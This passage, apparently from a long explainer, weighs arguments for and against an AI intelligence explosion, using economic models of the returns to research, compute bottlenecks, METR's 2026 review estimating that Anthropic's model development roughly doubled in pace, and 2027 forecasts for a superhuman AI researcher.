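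He argues next that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The fish near the surface that bite at anything go first, and later catches take hours or days. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

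The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the progress of computer chips with the research that went into them. Thorstad reports that progress per unit of research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held over those years only because the industry put in far more labour and capital.

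AI researchers might avoid some of this decline. Human scientists have to learn more and more before they can contribute anything new, and machines are good at storing knowledge. But Thorstad thinks the main cause is that any sensible researcher, human or not, makes the easy discoveries first and leaves the harder ones for later.

His third reason for doubt is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight. This is a good argument against an explosion that takes days, but it leaves room for a great deal of progress, because research that went ten times faster would do a decade's work in a year.

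The fourth argument is that AI will run into physical limits. The best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes circuits overheat. Every route to better AI must eventually meet limits like these. But the limits might lie slightly above the human level or a million times beyond it, and we can't tell which from this argument.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues' study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

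This last argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In the Elo rating system for chess, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. The computer scientist Toby Walsh notes more generally in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure it on a logarithmic scale. Thorstad is right that more computing power doesn't automatically bring proportionately more intelligence. But for a feedback loop, the relevant measure is how quickly the improved system can make further improvements.

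### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

David Chalmers defends his proportionality thesis by comparing what Alan Turing designed with what an average person designs. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy improvements. Even if a small gain in ability produced a large gain in results then, it might not do so after many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

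Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He says the speed at which intelligence grows equals the design effort that goes into AI, which he calls optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. If a system's intelligence doubles, its design effort doubles too. With constant recalcitrance, this gives only exponential growth. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so a system twice as intelligent improves four times as fast in absolute terms.

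Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. People could simplify the first computer simulation of a brain and run it faster, train a system on far more text, or give it better hardware. Thorstad accepts that all of this could happen but sees no reason to think it would make a machine far more intelligent than us. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which has helped us only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that a system might start to improve itself rapidly once its general reasoning passes some level. Thorstad replies that these suggestions merely restate the hope that an intelligence explosion will occur.

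He is most persuasive on the history, which points towards rising recalcitrance, not the falling recalcitrance that Bostrom infers from it. Bostrom supposes that computer systems have doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. But the eighteen-fold fall in research productivity shows that the effort was not constant, and intelligence did not double whenever hardware did.

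### What Walsh adds

Walsh offers some objections that Thorstad does not. He thinks people who expect a singularity confuse being good at a task with being good at improving one's ability to learn. In 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this hadn't helped anyone improve how they learned. Human engineers had improved the learning method themselves, with great effort. People, too, can learn almost any particular skill but find it hard to become better learners in general. This objection was stronger when AI systems could recognise speech but couldn't write software. A system that writes and tests programs can at least work on the programs that train its successors.

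He also doubts that the human level is a special threshold. Intelligence ranges from the cockroach through the mouse to us, and humans vary a lot. Even if we could build a machine as clever as ourselves, it might not be clever enough to start an intelligence explosion. The level at which improvement takes off, if there is one, could be well above ours, or it could be lower, since a machine might not need every human ability to improve AI.

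Walsh argues from computational complexity that, for some problems, even exponential progress in computing brings only modest gains. If the time needed to solve a problem doubles with each item added to it, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time. No amount of speed solves a problem that is mathematically undecidable. Walsh concedes that these results mostly concern worst cases, and that good approximate answers are often enough for AI.

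Yet in the same article Walsh predicted superhuman AI within thirty or forty years, between 2046 and 2056, when a person now aged forty would be sixty to seventy. He thought people might have to painfully program much of it themselves.

### How diminishing returns and feedback combine

Both sides can agree that improvements to AI become harder to find. The outcome depends on how quickly this happens compared with how quickly AI gets better at finding them. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a simple example.

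Imagine one AI researcher that writes one paper a month on a fixed stock of computers. After two months and two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before.

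Economists have a general version of this, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 and which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let *S* be the level of software, on a scale where doubling *S* lets the same computers do twice as much research, and let *R* be the research input. Then

growth rate of S = c × R<sup>λ</sup> / S<sup>β</sup>

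The constant *c* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β is 0, progress never becomes harder. If β is 1, doubling *S* halves the growth that the same research produces.

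Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the research input rises in proportion to *S*, and the formula becomes

growth rate of S = c × S<sup>λ−β</sup>

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research or *r*, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. An explosion therefore requires *r* above 1.

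Bostrom supposed that constant effort had produced steady doublings, which amounts to setting β at zero. Bloom and his co-authors' evidence shows that β was positive for chips, so Thorstad is right to reject the assumption. But an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ, and the chip figures suggest that it was. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold increase in research is 4.2 doublings, so transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research. The standard evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore implies an *r* of about 5 for chips, though chips need factories as well as ideas.

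### Ten doublings

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows the total times.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 13% shorter | The same | 23% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 52 days | 6 months | 3 years 3 months |
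| Ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 2.9 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| Twenty doublings (about a millionfold gain) | 3.6 years | 10 years | 136 years |

With *r* at 1.2, the model reaches infinity after 3.9 years, so it must stop being accurate before then. With *r* at 0.7, progress slows from the start and there is no explosion. Software still improves a thousandfold in fifteen years, though a millionfold gain would take longer than any human lifetime. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent the explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" happen, without making superhuman AI remote.

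The dates depend on more than *r*. If λ is 1 and β is 1.43, *r* is again 0.7, but each doubling takes 35% longer than the last and ten of them take 27 years. The starting speed matters even more. The table starts with a doubling time of six months, which is about how fast Eth and Davidson estimate AI software already doubles in efficiency, so it includes no initial jump from automation. They expect a jump, because the computers that train a leading system could then run a huge number of copies of it, and they guess that the doubling time might fall to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, the fifteen years in the table would shrink to two and a half.

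A thousandfold gain in *S* is also not the same as a thousandfold gain in intelligence, since it might consist entirely of running a thousand times as many human-level researchers. Vinge's doubts about a very fast dog apply to that larger workforce. But companies can also use more efficient training methods to train bigger AI models, which have tended to gain new abilities. The model leaves out the separate uncertainty about how much of the gain would produce better thinking, not just more of it.

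### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research on it has grown. If research grows 30% a year and software efficiency grows 60% a year, both measured in logarithms, *r* is about 2. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
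| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solving logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method for allocating resources | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Most of these are above 1, but the uncertainty is large. The range for computer vision, the field they considered most relevant, is 0.8 to 2.4. For algorithms in general, they divided a 28% yearly improvement by the roughly 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and warned readers to be especially sceptical of the result.

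Eth and Davidson then raised *r* by up to a factor of two because better training combines with other improvements, such as tools that help a model carry out long tasks. They raised it by a similar amount again because the data measure how efficiently software does old things and mostly miss its new abilities. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. Some of the software progress may have depended on the growth in computing power throughout the period they studied, so they cut the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of computers. These adjustments are judgements, and each is large enough to move a typical estimate across the dividing line.

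The underlying data are also poor. A count of researchers doesn't measure how good they are or how many of them work on the problem in question. The vision estimate concerns the cost of training a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running each one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the returns for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and the ranges include values both above and below 1. They concluded that an explosion is hard to rule out, but that the measures of both research and progress are very imperfect.

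Davidson and Thomas Houlden used *r* to estimate how large an explosion might be. In a summary of their paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), they gave about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They acknowledge that this paper and the earlier one both draw heavily on the same estimates from Epoch AI researchers, so it isn't independent support for the earlier work.

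*r* cannot stay above 1 forever, because any given computer has some best possible software, and *r* must fall to zero as AI approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be just above the human level. They expect that training the first fully automated researchers will take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that there is plenty of room to make AI more efficient.

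### Would a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

AI systems that do research need computers both to think and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If AI multiplied the number of researchers by a thousand and the computers stayed the same, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as before.

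How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, research needs thought and computing power in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra computers. If σ is between 0 and 1, more thought helps, but only up to a limit. If σ is above 1, enough thought can make up for any shortage of computing power.

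Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, thought and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop. Their second model accounts for the increasing computing power needed for experiments on the newest systems. In this model, σ is close to 0, and the shortage could block an explosion. They had little data, especially on wages and on how much computing power went into research. The 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their results inconclusive.

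The two models differ on whether researchers must test an idea at full size. Eth and Davidson think smaller tests are often enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better software also means each experiment needs less computing power, and AI researchers, which don't tire, could find more bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as they have the answer. But predicting how a known method will behave when scaled up is easier than finding out whether a new one will work at all.

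Some evidence suggests that new methods depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that training methods for language models improve by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would be useless without more computing power, so progress on fixed hardware would soon stop. But researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because companies kept buying large computers. If the supply of computing power stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of improvement.

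Training a leading model may also take months, and a new model can't help with research until it is trained. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could spend part of each gain on speed. If training became thirty times more efficient, they could train a system ten times larger in a third of the time. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. Some research steps also have to wait for others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI. According to the report's title, such limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI does all the research.

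Hendrik Luuk, who works on machine learning at the drug company Pfizer, simulated the problem of slow tests. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026), a researcher repeatedly chooses a hypothesis and tests it. A clever researcher picks the best available hypothesis 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time; otherwise, both choose at random. If one hypothesis in twenty is useful, the clever researcher succeeds in 90.5% of tests and the ordinary one in 14.5%, so the clever one advances about six times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, however rare useful hypotheses are. Even a researcher that always picked the best hypothesis took 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster.

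Luuk's model partly includes this limit, because its clever researchers choose better tests but cannot invent faster ones. He also accepts that the limit mostly doesn't apply to purely digital work. Most AI research is digital, so his argument applies more to drugs or new materials than to software. Large training runs fall in between, since they are digital but can still take months.

Besides computing power and time, a few research tasks that only people can do might limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of improvement, one that lets AI do more research with the same computing power and one that reduces the share of tasks that need people. If people still do a tenth of the work at the old speed, then by Thorstad's reasoning AI can make research at most ten times faster, however efficient it becomes. If AI learns to do nine-tenths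 of what remains, the limit rises to a hundred times. The model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, so it cannot be used to judge whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Most of these estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough while people still do much of it. They look for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

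- the returns to research, *r*
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- the amount by which capability rises when software becomes more efficient

For the first, they take *r* to be about 1, since both software efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index and find that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With *r* at 1, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, so research effort would have to double every 4.5 points, or rise by about 15% per point.

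Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for the second quantity, so they estimated it roughly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. If productivity quadrupled over 16 points, it doubled every 8 points, or rose about 9% a point. On these figures, the feedback has a little over half the strength it needs to sustain itself. The researchers conclude that it is "not currently strong enough", though it seems to be strengthening.

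The conclusion is less certain than it looks. They cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still tripled, *r* would be 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, and the same 9% would exceed it. But the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as they acknowledge. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% a point, which is below the threshold on either estimate of *r*. The calculation also averages over the whole period since early 2025, so it could hide a recent improvement.

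If AI did all the research, the second quantity would be very different. Doubling efficiency would double research effort, except for experiments, and the outcome would depend on *r* and the supply of computing power. The loop could therefore become strong later even if it is weak today.

An acceleration might also be temporary or narrow. Some parts of the software have little room for improvement. If a program already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency. AI could improve such parts quickly and then have to wait for progress on the rest, so the acceleration would be temporary. The acceleration could also be confined to work whose results a computer can check, such as improving algorithms.

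However, the calculation leaves out the effect of reinvested revenue. More capable AI earns more revenue, which companies are already spending on more chips and data to make AI more capable still. This loop is slower than the software loop, but it could sustain progress after software improvements alone no longer can. It could also fail. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

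The companies have most of the figures that would narrow this down. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and computers, and how many technical advances come from AI. The best test of whether computing power is a bottleneck would be to randomly vary how much labour and computing power research teams get, but this would be expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

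## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Cunningham and colleagues had to guess how much AI speeds up AI research, because the companies kept most of the figures private. On 5 November 2026 METR published an unusually detailed outside look at Anthropic's figures. METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up came from its researchers' use of AI. They called the estimate highly uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence before publication.

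AI is therefore probably already speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. It is much less clear by how much, or whether the effect will keep growing.

### What the companies report

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic divides its work into stages. At first, its staff wrote code and documents themselves. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code from early chatbots, and from 2025 they used coding agents, which could write and edit whole files. Agents can now run code and hand over hours of work to other agents. Anthropic gives the date of the last stage, in which agents build and train new models themselves, as "20XX?".

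Anthropic also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. That figure measures how much staff use AI, but not how much time it saves them. AI could write nearly all the code without speeding up research if checking it took staff as long as writing it themselves.

In September Anthropic published a more telling measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly all of it plausibly automated by the end of that year. But the February and August figures fit very different curves. A straight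 line through them reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve that starts at 1% passes 90% in early 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is the hardest to automate.

OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028 and describes its progress as strong, according to The Indian Express. Its published success rates, such as 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, are for single tasks. A company can automate many tasks without progressing much faster if the slowest ones are not automated. METR therefore tried to measure how fast the models were improving.

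### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

Anthropic showed METR the test scores of unreleased models, figures on the computing power it used for training, and records of how much more efficient its training methods had become. METR also saw how many people worked at Anthropic, which staff the company credited with particular advances, how much code they produced, and how much they spent on running AI agents. METR's staff did about fifteen interviews and wrote a report of roughly a hundred pages, which Anthropic then cut down for publication.

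The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's comparison that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025.

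The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier estimate of 1.7, given in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer unreleased models. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that Claude Mythos was a single large jump in an otherwise steady trend, which one could still argue from the public models alone.

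After weighing the index together with everything else they had seen, most METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

A doubled pace is not yet an intelligence explosion, because the pace could have doubled once and then levelled off. METR saw hints that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, but it left them out of its estimate and listed them among the reasons the estimate might be too low.

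### How much of it comes from AI?

METR had thought any marked acceleration would be surprising. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and progress in AI has depended on ever more computing power, so a much faster pace would probably require remarkable growth in some other input.

METR had Anthropic's training figures and was confident that faster growth in training computing power, the obvious rival explanation, did not cause the doubled pace of progress. Anthropic had been adding computers all along, but steady growth in computing power would explain only a steady pace. To explain the doubling, training computing power would have had to grow faster after October 2025 than before.

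If so, the methods must have improved by more than the headline figure suggests. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power still contributes the same amount each year, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.

Even with the computers used for training ruled out, the acceleration could have causes other than AI. A company may hire more people, use more computing power for experiments, or have a run of good ideas. METR thought that such causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since. For October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This figure is a judgement, because nobody can compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that doesn't use AI.

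Researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. They said it can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though some saw "signs of life". METR found an early, partial form of recursive self-improvement, in which people still make the important decisions.

### What could be wrong with the estimate

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR made other reasonable choices about how to analyse the scores, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

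The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look worse by comparison. Only the first explanation would count heavily against a doubling.

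Evidence from the rest of the industry fits the lower figure better. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen only 17% faster since August 2025 than Epoch's index since late 2024. Anthropic may really have sped up more than its rivals. It may also have started from an unusually slow period, which METR lists as one reason its estimate of the acceleration could be too high.

A more basic limitation is that the index consists of tasks with clear answers, which a computer or another language model can grade. Many of these tests are also close to saturation, so better models can't score much higher on them. METR was less sure how much faster Anthropic was progressing on messy tasks that are hard even to define. If AI helps most with the kind of work that the tests measure, Anthropic could be doubling its pace on the index while improving much more slowly at research judgement. But the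 index has at times understated how much the models' real-world effects grew, so it could instead be understating the speed-up.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

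Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. This worry is reasonable, but also convenient for a company about to sell shares to the public. thezvi infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but readers can't tell from the redactions how strong the missing evidence is.

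METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

### Why METR discounted a twelvefold gain

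Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than the index suggests. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about twelve times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had claimed about half that.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered quickly and without much thought, and a gain in one person's output doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. Suppose that 45% of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs and experiments, which AI doesn't shorten. Staff who do everything else six times as fast will finish the project 1.8 times as fast, and staff who do it twelve times as fast will finish only twice as fast. A doubling of reported productivity in a few months would then have shortened the project by less than a tenth, so the polls and METR's estimate could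 both be right.

But people also judge their own productivity badly. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on software they knew well, with AI tools for some tasks and without them for others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, so the result is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed now, but the trial is still good evidence that they can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

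METR had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such impressions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from the company and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, and METR objected to the framing and coarseness of the questions. METR also found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

It is also unclear what such a gain means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines the fourfold gain that Anthropic had reported. Anthropic would have to value having its AI as much as having no AI but technical employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain of that kind as very unlikely, and as a reason to expect superhuman AI much sooner if it were real.

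### Anthropic's own estimates

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, which METR was able to read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

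The disagreement was therefore more about wording than numbers, but the wording mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research, and describing its acceleration as less than twofold makes the company sound further from danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Based on her colleagues' assessment of Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra thought the company had passed the point its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

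In September Anthropic still did not claim that AI had doubled the speed of its research. thezvi recalls that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. After METR's report, McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy.

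Anthropic's and METR's estimates agree fairly well, within a range of about 1.5 to 2. But they are not independent, because METR used Anthropic's index and internal data and had help from the two Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject.

### From Anthropic's data to 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose it over the best human research team in the world if it could not have both. They also give a 35–65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

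If, as METR estimates, Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2<sup>0.8</sup> is 1.74). That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. It also takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If 45% of a project's time is waiting, staff have to work about four times as fast to finish it 1.7 times as fast.

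From there they use several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in research taste | The recent pace continues without rising further | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in staff productivity | Self-reported gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | AI keeps taking over research tasks as it has lately | Late 2027 |
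| Trend in research gains per index point | Each point of capability helps research more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model | AI already speeds up progress 1.7 times | February 2027 |

Research taste is the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The first method extends the recent trend in a straight line, so its estimate of 2027 doesn't assume an intelligence explosion. That estimate is therefore harder to dismiss than the one from the last method, which includes the further speed-up from automation.

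For the last method, the group used its existing model, which simulates AI progress many times under different assumptions. It kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Half of those runs reach the superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the group also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because this ruled out many of the runs in which the speed-up was growing fastest.

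Lifland and colleagues acknowledge a problem with this filtering. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability of under 4% to a speed-up this large by November. A model that assigned such a low probability to what happened may have the wrong structure, and keeping only the few runs that match the facts cannot correct an error that all the runs share. The group looked for the cause of the mismatch and reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that they had published in a hurry and might have made mistakes, though they thought these very unlikely to change the result.

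The surviving runs also rely on strong assumptions about current AI. In the typical run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's tests that November, in which its staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, but it is one where taste matters.

Most of the methods use data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. One extends the staff's own reports of their productivity, which METR hardly trusted. Several others rely on METR's estimate of the acceleration. If progress had actually accelerated by a factor of 1.4, the figure METR got with all developers' models, and AI's share were still 80%, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to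 1.3 this year, so the result would not be surprising and there would be much less reason to move the date.

The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. That scenario had AI doing all of a company's programming by March 2027. By late 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo expected human-level AI around 2030, because progress had fallen behind the scenario. In August 2026 he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, which was the most bullish forecast in the group. By November all of the group's forecasters thought that milestone likely in 2027. These dates refer to different milestones, so they aren't directly comparable, but the forecasters clearly respond to evidence. They also moved by more than a year largely because of one report, which shows how easily such forecasts can change.

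The forecast depends on the industry not slowing down, but Lifland and colleagues want it to pause, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for a slower pace. If companies did what either of them asks, the forecast would fail, but not because it was wrong about the technology.

### Is the loop strong enough?

Ramez Naam argued in September, before METR's report, that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be several times stronger to produce an intelligence explosion. METR's figures allow a rough check of this.

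Suppose that in a normal year software efficiency and research inputs both triple, and that software becomes twice as hard to improve each time its efficiency doubles. The pace of progress then stays constant. If Anthropic made two years' progress in one, its software became nine times as efficient and nine times as hard to improve. To still go 1.7 times as fast, it would have needed about fifteen times the research effort. Normal growth in people and computers supplies a factor of three, so AI must have supplied a factor of about five. To keep up the pace without any growth in people or computers, AI would have needed to supply the full factor of nine. Measured in doublings, AI supplied 2.3 of the 3.2 required, or about three-quarters.

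With the lower acceleration of 1.4, the same calculation puts the loop at a little under half the strength it would need to sustain itself, which is closer to Naam's view. The calculation treats all progress on the index as progress in software, and if research gets harder more slowly than it assumes, the loop could already be near the point where it sustains itself. On these assumptions, METR's report is consistent with Naam's conclusion that the loop was too weak, but the gap may be smaller than he thought.

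A feedback loop below that line can still lead to a superhuman AI researcher fairly soon, because companies keep buying computers and hiring people. The feedback should also become much stronger if AI takes over the last tasks that hold researchers up. The forecasts for 2027 therefore depend more on how soon AI can do those tasks than on how strong the loop is now.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop further progress within the next twelve months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident in its conclusion. This part of the assessment matters most for 2027, but it is also the part outsiders can check least, because Anthropic redacted the details.

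Naam later objected that AI is still unreliable on the work OpenAI's researchers actually give it. This is compatible with METR's finding, because METR measured how much faster people progress with AI's help. Naam's objection counts against the idea that AI could soon replace those people.

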